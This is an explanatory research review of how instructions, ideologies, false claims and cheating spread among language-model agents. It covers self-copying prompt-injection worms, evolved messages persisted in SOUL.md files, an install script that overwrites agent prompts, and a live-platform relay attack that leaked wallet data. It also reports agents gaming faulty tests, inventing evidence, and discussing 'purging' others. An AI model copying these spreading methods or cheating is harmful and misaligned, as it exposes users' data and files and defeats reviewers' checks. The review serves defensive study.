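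Cohen and colleagues describe the attack text x by its effect on a model G. With ordinary text w before it and y after it,

G(w, x, y) → payload, x

If a model's output contains the message it received, the output can have the same effect on the next model. Researchers tested this on their own email program, running on virtual machines, with their own emails. A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in one setup, about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. It adds that the study did not observe a worm on public email systems.

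Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied teams of agents in which only the first reads outside documents. They compared an attack that copied itself with one that told the first agent to pass an instruction to the second. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the non-copying attack struggled to get past two agents. The self-copying attack went further, though it succeeded about 20% less often than when agents shared the full conversation. It worked better against GPT-4o than against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom recognised the attack, but it more often copied it incompletely or failed to act on it.

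Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The attack reached everyone in about 5 turns in the smallest town and 11 in the largest. Agents had to retrieve the saved message for the attack to spread, but each agent recalled only the three memories with the highest combined scores for recency, relevance and importance. The model that rated importance gave the attack text 1.94 out of 10, and the attack died out after three turns. When the researchers added wording that manipulated the rating, the score rose to 10 and the attack spread.

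### Six coding agents and a message improved by trial and error

Morris II relied on software that stored every email word for word. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether agents would spread an idea by persuading one another in open conversation. In their first scenario, six agents worked on a coding project for 30 turns each. Five had ordinary instructions, took tasks from a queue and kept private memory files. The sixth could only send direct messages, and its system prompt gave it one of four ideologies and a drive to spread it. Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The other two were the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans.

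It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers used an evolutionary search to find it. Another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote the sixth agent's system prompt over about nine generations. Each version ran in four trials and was scored on how strongly the other agents adopted the idea. Kimi received the scores and proposed changes to the highest-scoring versions, while a penalty for near-duplicates kept the pool varied. The researchers used Kimi because Claude models refused the task.

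At the end of each run, the software warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them a last chance to write to memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as an infection. An agent that just retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause, for example by designing a tool for whale conservation. This test is strict, but it depends on the agent writing to memory. DeepSeek V3.2 failed to do so in the AI welfare runs, apparently through lack of skill, so its low score there is poor evidence of resistance.

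AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign ideas spread much more widely. All of the ideas spread less when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. The prompts had evolved in a team where the first agent could message everyone, so the search had not favoured wording that still works when a second agent passes it on.

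Some infected agents abandoned their work. One group of Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact researchers, though they had no email. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy wrote scripts to copy their manifesto into other files and often discussed isolating or "purging" agents that had not joined. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, the agents sent commands to the service that manages their cloud server.

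### A chain of agents whose context is wiped

Repeated messages can sustain an idea in a team that keeps talking. The second scenario removed that support. Two agents on separate computers could exchange messages for 10 turns each, then the software erased the conversation and kept only their files. Each agent started with an empty memory file and a file called SOUL.md, which described its character and goals. As in OpenClaw, the software loaded SOUL.md into the system prompt at the start of every session, and the agent could edit it.

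The researchers put the message into the first agent's SOUL.md and paired copies of that agent with fresh ones. After each conversation, a model checked whether the fresh agent's files now held the message and enough instruction to make the agent spread it when it next woke. If so, the agent counted as infected and met new agents at the next hop. The researchers fixed the number of meetings per hop, which would otherwise have grown exponentially. For example, if 20 meetings produce ten infected agents, the infection rate for that hop is 50%, and each of the ten then meets two new agents.

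Prompts from the coding scenario did poorly here. Those for AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect any new agents. Three others lasted ten hops, but the last agents showed little of the ideology.

Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore evolved new messages in the chain itself. In each generation, they ran nine candidates over two hops, kept the best three, and had Kimi read the conversations and write three variants of each. They usually did this for up to 14 generations. A weak message can get through two hops by luck, so the finalists also had to survive five hops, usually with 20 meetings at each. The infection rates from this scenario are for messages selected through a long search, and an ordinary message that asks readers to share it would probably spread much less.

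### Why the content drifts unless agents copy it exactly

An agent that passes on an idea in its own words changes it a little, as in the game of telephone. After several hops, a message about American dominance became a remark that agents depend on the type of computer they run on. A call for AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the practice of treating the next agent as real. The default text in SOUL.md about being helpful added to the drift, because agents were often reluctant to overwrite it and merged the message with it instead.

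The researchers measured the drift by asking infected agents questions designed to bring out the ideology and scoring the answers from 0 to 2. In some chains, these scores fell while the infection rate held steady. The check on the files at each hop removed agents that were unlikely to spread the message, but in these runs it kept agents that had lost the original idea, as long as the request to pass something on survived.

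The evolutionary search eventually solved this by adding instructions to copy the text word for word. Gemini 3 Flash often complied with requests to replace its whole SOUL.md with the message. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less compliant, so the successful messages included instructions to create additional files and share those exactly.

In runs of 20 hops, with every file except SOUL.md erased between sessions, some agents edited the message before saving it. Some of the altered versions that survived infected more agents than the original did, although no one had selected them for this. Their changes included softer wording and a note naming the agent that had introduced the text.

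Many of the evolved messages also used similar language about consciousness, resonance and networks of "nodes". Most of this language was there before any selection, so its frequency is weak evidence about what spreads. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of Kimi's first drafts and 99% of the evolved messages. When the researchers stopped telling Kimi about context wipes and SOUL.md, the share of first drafts with these themes fell to 53%. Removing the themes usually weakened the harmful ideologies, but some messages without them still spread well.

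### Messages in the system prompt travel further

The team also evolved four messages to make agents perform an action instead of adopting a belief. The actions ranged from creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four messages spread through chains of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Of the infected agents, 88% saved the message in SOUL.md, and the rest saved it in other files. The table shows what happened when infected agents interacted with new ones.

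| Where the sender held the message | New agent infected | Sender failed to spread it | New agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, saved there by the agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file, saved there by the agent | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The infection rate is the product of two shares:

infection rate = share of senders that spread the message properly × share of those attempts that succeed

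This is 0.77 × 0.71 ≈ 0.55 for messages in SOUL.md and 0.32 × 0.53 ≈ 0.17 for messages in other files. Most of the gap comes from the first share. When the message is in its system prompt, an agent sees the instruction to spread it as soon as it wakes. If the same text is in another file, the agent may not read it in time, or may dismiss it as an old note.

A weakness of the comparison is that the agents chose where to save the message. An agent that saved it in a less important file may already have been less convinced by it. Assigning the location at random would separate the effect of location from that of the agent's initial conviction.

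### Harmful content and resistant models

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. No harmful ideology spread through Claude Haiku 4.5 in either scenario. The search also found no message that made Haiku agents pass on a request to leak secrets, though one message had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. But Haiku agents did spread a request to delete files when the message presented the deletion as helpful. The main search missed that message, but Claude Opus, a more capable model, found it by testing and revising one version at a time. An agent's resistance therefore seems to depend on how harmful a request looks to it, which an attacker can partly control.

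Capability alone did not predict which models would resist. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, although less so when its SOUL.md was empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the message even when it was in Sonnet's own SOUL.md, deleted it and warned the other agent. The messages had evolved against Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so the comparison favours the other models, but a search aimed directly at Sonnet also failed. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or in its fellows programme, so a replication by another group would be useful.

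The action messages most easily infected agents with no task and an empty SOUL.md. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and forgot to pass the message on. Giving them a vivid personality, such as a pirate's, did not protect them. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped these messages almost completely.

### A simulated social network and Moltbook

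An agent gives its full attention to a message in a direct conversation, but a post on a social network competes with other posts for attention. To test safely whether a message could spread through posts, Papadopoulos and colleagues built Clawstagram, a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network that had tens of thousands of active AI agents at its peak. For this to happen, an agent had to read an infected post, save its message, and, after its context was wiped, write a new post that could infect the next reader.

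No message infected an agent at the second hop, even when the payload was harmless and SOUL.md was empty. Some posts infected a first reader, but the other posts on the site were full of philosophy, and the infected agents wrote reflective essays in which the original request was hard to find. Agents were also more suspicious of posts than of direct messages.

The researchers had partial success only when they added conventional malware. In that version, the post persuaded agents to run an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md with an exact copy of the message. This worked for one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT-5.4, and it did not work with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test a second hop, where the exact copy should have helped most.

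They then searched the real Moltbook for self-spreading messages, using 1.4 million posts dated up to 18 March 2026. They set aside about half, which belonged to a spam campaign for a digital token. They used a keyword search and a model's judgement to narrow the rest to about 2,000 posts by 400 authors that seemed intended to spread. They then looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

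The most prominent attempt urged agents to post in a particular forum and to append the invitation to everything they wrote. Seven accounts posting at matching intervals produced most of the activity. A few other agents complied, but posting dwindled soon after the seven accounts stopped, so the message had probably spread no more than one hop. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. It also became popular with people, who may have helped to spread it. The search would have missed a message that spread without an explicit request, so its negative result applies mainly to the kind of message the experiments used.

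An attacker has little need for a self-spreading message on an open network, where one account can post to everyone. Such a message is more useful inside a company, where an outsider may be able to reach only the agent that answers customer email, while another agent several hops away has the payment details.

### Microsoft's test on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on an internal company platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, used forums, direct messages and a marketplace. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and had weeks of conversation history. A message presented as a relay game asked one agent to send back private data from its user's wallet, choose another agent and forward the instructions to it.

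The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data and forwarded the message. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. By then it had caused over 100 calls to the models, charged to the agents' users.

Accounts differ on how many agents the message reached. The first report gives six, and uses "more than 100" only for the size of the platform and the number of model calls. A week later, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which shares several contributors with the first report, stated that single malicious messages had spread through more than 100 agents in this work. Six is the better-supported figure. Microsoft Research reports a single case and gives no failure rate, so the case shows that such a loop can happen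 on a working platform, but not how often.

The message succeeded where the Clawstagram posts had failed, perhaps because it travelled by direct message, because the agents kept their context between hops, or because forwarding was part of the game, so no agent had to rewrite its own files first.

Other tests on the platform show that agents can spread an attack without being asked to copy it. The researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another, then nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented supporting evidence. In another test, the researchers told an agent that it was helping a new colleague settle in and asked it to report back on the colleague's setup. The agent expanded this short request into a friendly questionnaire and obtained the user's medical schedule and emergency contact over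 five messages. Its rewording made the request more convincing and removed every trace of the attacker in a single step between agents, whereas rewording in the chain experiments had diluted ideas.

Resistance spread the same way. A few agents began posting warnings without being instructed to, and one wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post. Other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

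## False claims and bad examples in conversation between agents

A false claim can also spread without any request to pass it on, because agents use one another's reports in their own work.

In an early demonstration, *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered one agent's weights so that it held a chosen false fact, and trained it to back up its statements with evidence. They put it in a group chat with agents that had ordinary instructions and randomly assigned personalities. The other agents took up the false fact more often as the conversation went on, and the altered agent did as well as before on a test of general knowledge. Later experiments with newer models show that a claim can also spread from an agent with unaltered weights.

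### One source counted three times

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the wristband leads its class. Three other agents then tell it that the claim is correct. All three have read the same paid article, but none of them mentions it.

How far the agent should change its mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely such a message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives

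new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. If the likelihood ratio is 3 and the agent treats the messages as independent, it multiplies by 3 three times:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. But the three messages rest on a single article, so the agent should multiply only once, which gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. Messages from two more agents that had read the article would raise the mistaken figure to 96%, while the correct one would stay at 25%.

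Language models don't work through this formula when they read messages, but they can make the same kind of error. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) describes agents becoming more confident in unsupported claims as the claims reappear in a conversation, because the agents take agreement as a sign of correctness. Agents often lack the information to avoid this error, since a message that recommends the wristband without naming a source looks the same whether the sender tested the product or read about it in another agent's message. Agents that run on the same model may also share a mistake from training, so they are not fully independent even if they have never exchanged a message.

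### How a stubborn agent moves a group

Repetition can also work through persistence, when one agent keeps stating its view and the others gradually move towards it. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of this process in 1990 to describe how people's opinions change in groups. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each agent's next view mixes its starting view with the current views in the group:

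bᵢ(t + 1) = g × sᵢ + (1 − g) × (wᵢ₁b₁(t) + wᵢ₂b₂(t) + … + wᵢₙbₙ(t))

Here bᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i gives the claim in round t, and sᵢ is its starting probability. The weights w add up to 1 and set how much each view, including agent i's own current one, influences agent i. The number g, between 0 and 1, is the agent's attachment to its starting view.

Take three agents that give equal weight to all three current views. One always holds the belief 1, meaning that it is certain the wristband is the best. The other two start at 0 and have g = 0.2. They always share the same view, x, which changes in each round to

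new x = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (1 + x + x) ÷ 3

After three rounds, x has gone from 0 to 0.27, 0.41 and 0.48. It settles where both sides of the equation are equal, at x = 4/7, or about 0.57. If the two agents have no attachment to their starting view, the equation becomes x = (1 + 2x) ÷ 3, and the only solution is x = 1. They end up certain of the claim, although the stubborn agent has offered no evidence for it.

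Averaging the group's views is a different error from counting one source three times. An average always stays within the range of those views, so three agents that all start at 25% stay there. An agent that treats each view as fresh evidence can become much more confident than any of the three.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested how well the model describes language models. Groups of agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one agent instructed to defend a wrong answer. In every round, each agent stated the probability it gave to each option. The researchers later fitted the model's equation, which the agents never saw, to these probabilities. Across six language models and two sets of questions, the equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh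 and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77% to 97%.

Groups usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also predict the last three rounds well. The fit is better evidence that agents move smoothly towards their neighbours' views than that the equation correctly explains why.

The stubborn agent's position also mattered. In groups of six, honest agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 65% of cases when all messages passed through the stubborn agent. The figure was 33% when all agents could talk to each other, and 24% when the stubborn agent could talk only to a central coordinator. These averages cover only questions that the group answered correctly without the stubborn agent.

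### One seeded error in six agent frameworks

Building a product is more complex than discussing a quiz question, since each agent's output becomes the next agent's starting material. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied six popular software frameworks for organising agents into teams. Each team had three or four agents with roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. The researchers gave one agent an outdated notice about a move to a new data source, then counted how many agents relied on it, excluding any that rejected it.

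In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, 89.2% did on average. Reviewers in several of these teams did not stop the error. Here too, the spread depended on where the error started. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, but one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% and 15.9% of agents.

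The error was unusually strong because the researchers placed the notice in the first agent's system prompt, which agents treat as reliable. In a separate test, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the team's final product. They ran each combination of framework and task type 60 times. A plain false statement affected few final products in most combinations, but it affected 46.7% in one. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy, it affected 85% to 100% of final products in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth. Presenting it as an urgent security measure had a similar effect.

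In these teams, a false claim often disappeared when it was stated plainly but usually persisted when it looked like a project rule. A likely reason is that an agent can check a factual claim against what it already knows, but has nothing to check a company's internal policy against. A false claim worded as policy is also harder to distinguish from an instruction, since a rule tells the agents what to do.

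Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds on them. As evidence, they report that a correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of faulty work, and one at the sixth step came after 3.9. But a later correction follows more faulty work almost by definition. The figures show that there is more to repair when a correction comes late, but not that agents are less willing to accept it.

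### When debate corrects an error

Developers sometimes have agents debate a question in the hope that they will catch one another's mistakes. To judge whether the debate itself helps, its result has to be compared with a simple vote. Suppose an agent answers correctly 80% of the time normally and 30% of the time after reading a misleading text. If three agents vote independently and one of them is misled, the majority is right with probability

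0.8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.736

The first term covers cases where both of the other agents are right, and the second covers cases where one of them and the misled agent are right. A group that is right 74% of the time looks resistant to the misleading text, even though its members haven't communicated. With two misled agents, the figure falls to 43%.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on questions of common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement, using false passages that pointed to a wrong answer. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages usually lowered it by no more than 6. The study also had three agents debate for up to five turns, without instructing any of them to deceive. It compared each debate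 with a vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the same number exposed to the false passage.

With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote without discussion. On the moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse when the agents voted at the end of the debate. With two or three misled agents, debate was up to 24 points better than the vote without discussion, and up to 29 points better when the last speaker's answer decided the result, but it didn't help Llama 3.3 on the common-sense questions.

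These results suggest that debate corrects an error when most of the group is wrong but someone can still argue for the right answer. If most of the group is right, a vote overrules the misled agent, and discussion mainly gives that agent a chance to persuade the others. Even where debate helped, groups in which all three agents had read the false passage still did 16 to 45 points worse than a single agent that had not read it.

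Misled agents disagreed with their peers far more often than other agents did, which gave them more chances to change a peer's answer. When they disagreed with a peer, the peer adopted their answer no more often than it adopted any other dissenter's. Other agents also adopted the misled agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

In groups of five, only 10% to 36% of the misled agents that began with a wrong answer finished with the right one, so honest majorities won mostly by outvoting them. On the common-sense questions, true information spread more easily than false information. Giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the corresponding harm.

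The debates used only false passages that two other models had judged misleading, and these did much more damage than the average passage. The harm in the debates is therefore closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

### When agents depend on one another's testimony

The agents in those debates could check a claim against their general knowledge. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) made this impossible by writing 120 stories in which someone moves an object three to five times. Each of five agents saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. The agents gave testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted. The researchers ran every story with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 agents, in 360 runs with only honest agents and 360 with one liar.

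The liar was always one of the two agents that had seen the last move. A majority of the other four agents found the right location in 72.50% of the honest runs and 14.17% of the runs with a liar. About half of the failures with a liar ended in agreement on the false location, and the rest ended in no agreement.

About 85% of the gap appeared as soon as the agents read the testimony, before the discussion started. Discussion then strengthened whichever account was ahead. It raised the share of correct majorities by 10.8 percentage points in honest groups, and the share of majorities for the false location by 15.8 points in groups with a liar.

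The second witness to the last move testified honestly, so the truth was available throughout. The remaining three agents mentioned the two witnesses about equally often, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the liar's version and 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's. Believing the liar may have been partly reasonable, because in a third of the stories the liar described the real last move and then invented a later one. The honest witness's report doesn't contradict that story, since it covers only what happened while that witness was present. This kind of lie also did the most damage, while lies that misdated a genuine earlier report did the least.

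In a test with GPT-5.5, one agent's false testimony misled the others even though that agent left before the discussion began. When the agent left without testifying, the others found the right location in 93 of 120 runs (77.5%). When it gave false testimony before leaving, the rate was 46.67 percentage points lower, at about 31%.

Yan and colleagues also traced how many steps separated each statement from the original testimony. By the last round of the main experiment, agents that relied only on the false account were on average 2.66 steps away from it, compared with 1.33 steps for those that relied only on the true one. Each step makes it harder to notice that several messages depend on one witness, which leads agents to count that witness more than once.

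Three agents with no first-hand information read the finished discussions and were more cautious than the participants. A majority of these outside agents chose the false location in 18 runs, compared with 51 runs for the participants. They gave more uncertain answers instead, and found the right location about as rarely as the participants did, in 32 runs compared with 31.

### When one agent copies another's cheating

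Agents can also copy what their teammates do, and checking facts would not prevent this because it requires no false claim. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. Vaid set out the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

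Every agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code and fail the test, or report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

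When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which a program marked each submission as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, while team agents who didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

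Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other models from the same company. In *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed results come from a single model.

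### Permission or a working method?

An accepted cheat suggests to other agents that the team tolerates cheating, and it also shows them code that passes the test. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so apparent approval matters, but most agents still copied the rejected cheat. When Vaid removed only the labels, copying fell slightly, from 81 to 74 of 84 agents. No honest solution could pass the test, so a working example was useful whatever its label.

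Careful review did not stop cheats from spreading either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. The code was still in the record for them to copy. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents more often (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84).

The habit could carry over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the earlier conversation remaining in the context.

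Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one programming problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Copying explains only part of the cheating. In the first round, only the planted agent's six neighbours, about 3% of the agents measured, could have seen its code, so most of the initial 11% must have had another cause. One possible cause is seeing honest teammates fail, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. A planted example does not always spread, since none of the 3,055 agents in networks working on a different programming problem cheated. This difference between the problems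 probably also contributes to the gap between 44% and 2%, because agents had cheating neighbours mainly where the problem made cheating attractive.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before any sign of approval. With one cheat in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning in the team chat, and 2 cheated after two. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Placement also mattered, since a warning note in the shared record, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

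## False claims kept in memory and in shared documents

In Vaid's experiments, cheats that the reviewer rejected still spread because the code stayed in the team's record. Stored text can reach agents that have never had contact with its author, even after the author has gone.

When agents both read and write such text, a false claim can circulate among them. An agent that accepts the claim records it in memory and publishes a page about it, and another agent finds the page and treats it as evidence. Unlike the self-copying instructions that researchers planted in agents' files, the claim can spread this way without telling agents to copy it.

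Yu and colleagues recorded the loop using an invented fitness tracker, the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan. One agent, the fabricator, had instructions to promote it. In the first round, an honest agent running GPT-5.5 found the fabricator's article and two real pages about other Xiaomi bands. It answered "uncertain" because only one page mentioned the Rowan. In the next round, its search returned three articles about the Rowan, one by the fabricator and two by other agents. The honest agent accepted the claim and published its own article.

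In another run, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 doubted that an invented Amazon division existed until it found a second article about the division. It then wrote that "two independent sources" confirmed the division, though both articles came from agents in the experiment. The search results showed titles and excerpts but no authors, so the agent had no direct way to see that the articles shared an origin.

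### Six agents and 540 invented claims

These runs belong to a larger experiment. Yu and colleagues used Claude models to help draft claims about things that do not exist, such as a seventh member of a real pop group, and searched the web to check that none of them existed. They dropped any claim that a small model accepted without evidence. The final set had 540 claims in eight subject areas, ranging from highly plausible to impossible. They also collected 1,618 real web pages on related topics, none of which mentioned the invented names, to fill a simulated web.

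Each run had six agents, including one fabricator, all using the same model. The fabricator first posted a message and an article in support of the claim. In each of the ten rounds that followed, every agent searched the simulated web and saw the top three results, its neighbours' latest messages and its private notes. It then gave its verdict on the claim and rewrote its notes. The fabricator published a new article every round, and so did each honest agent that accepted the claim.

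When the models answered without messages or search results, they accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other (the topology). The table averages the final rates over three topologies. For 260 of the claims, each honest agent also answered a follow-up question by recommending three items of the relevant kind, such as three fitness trackers. The last column gives the share of these answers that included the invented item.

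| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds | Recommended the invented item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 90.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.2% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% | 35.5% |
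| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% | 15.6% |

A model's low acceptance rate when asked alone did not predict what happened in a group. Accepting a claim also affected the recommendations models made in a later task, although less often than the acceptance rates might suggest. The two columns cover different sets of claims, and the invented item had to compete with real ones for one of three places in the recommendations.

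Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Yu and colleagues suggest that broader knowledge gives a model more ways to fit a new claim into what it already knows. But each model was also the fabricator in its own runs, so larger models may have written more convincing articles. A smaller test on 100 claims, with Qwen3-8B as the fabricator in every run, supports this second explanation, at least for the strongest models. Acceptance was 10.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 30.6% for GPT-5.5, compared with 47.2% and 52.3% in the main runs, though it rose for both Llama models. The main results therefore measure a model's persuasiveness as well as its credulity.

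Groups also tended to accept or reject a claim together. When agents running Claude Sonnet 5 could all message each other, the acceptance rate was 34.0%, and the five honest agents unanimously accepted 32.5% of the claims. The average acceptance rate on the remaining 67.5% was therefore (34.0 − 32.5) ÷ 67.5, or about 2%. The five agents shared a model and saw the same search results, so a vote among them would have added little protection.

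### Search results mattered more than conversation

Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B agents different combinations of messages, search and memory to find out which source persuaded the agents. The acceptance rate was 27.5% with messages alone. It was 85.0% with search alone, about the same as the 84.4% with all three. With memory alone it was 6.6%, close to the rate for the model on its own.

In a test without any other agents, Qwen3-8B accepted 88.1% of the false claims when one of ten search results was a fabricated article, and at least 98.0% when five or more were.

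Fabricated articles are easy to find because they have no competition. Many search methods give each word in a query a weight of roughly

ln(N ÷ n)

where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 pages, a word that appears on 500 of them has a weight of about 0.7, while a name that appears on one page has a weight of 6.9. An invented name appears only on the pages that promote it, so those pages rise to the top. Search methods that compare meaning instead of words gave almost the same acceptance rates in this experiment. The agents also used the claim itself as the query, which favours the fabricated articles more than a shopper's general question about fitness trackers would.

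Because search dominated, an agent far from the fabricator could still find its articles, and topology made little difference to the final acceptance rate for most models. It mainly affected timing. Among claims that took more than one round to settle, the last Qwen agent to accept did so after an average of 3.73 rounds when the group had two loosely linked communities, and 5.07 when everyone could message everyone. Extra fabricators also had only a small effect. With five honest agents, raising the number of fabricators from one to five increased acceptance from 84.4% to 88.5%.

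The loop made little difference to Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate, which was 84.4% when honest agents published each time they accepted a false claim and 83.1% when they never published. The fabricator's own articles had already persuaded most of them. Republishing may matter more for models that wait for a second source, as the GPT-5.5 and Claude agents did in the recorded examples, but Yu and colleagues ran this comparison only on Qwen3-8B.

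### After the fabricator left

In another test, the fabricator stopped posting before round 5, but its articles stayed on the simulated web and the honest agents kept their notes. From round 5 to round 10, the acceptance rate changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility, for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In runs where the fabricator stayed active, the final rate was at most 2.6 points higher. A group can thus keep accepting a false claim even when no one is still promoting it on purpose.

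The design made this outcome likely. The fabricator had published five articles by the time it left, and the honest agents could have added up to 20 more (five agents over four rounds). Each search returned only three results, so fabricated articles could fill all three places for the rest of the run, and the agents kept receiving the same evidence that had first persuaded them.

The test also doesn't show how much the agents' memories contributed. With search available, adding memory raised acceptance only from 85.0% to 86.0%. The memory-only condition doesn't answer this, because those agents had never seen the fabricator's evidence and so had nothing false to remember. A test that deleted the articles but kept the notes would show whether memory alone can sustain a claim.

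### Claims that nothing contradicts

Plausible claims spread most easily. Across the four Qwen models, the acceptance rate was 97.8% for highly plausible claims, 96.0% for moderately plausible ones, 83.9% for implausible ones and 82.4% for impossible ones. By subject, the rate ranged from 98.1% in commerce, where new products appear all the time, to 72.4% in mathematics.

The rate for impossible claims is less alarming than it looks, because some of the claims are about documents. One is that a 2024 paper identified the largest prime number and claimed that no larger one exists. A Gemini agent rejected this claim, citing Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. But an agent could accept that such a paper exists and still know that it is wrong.

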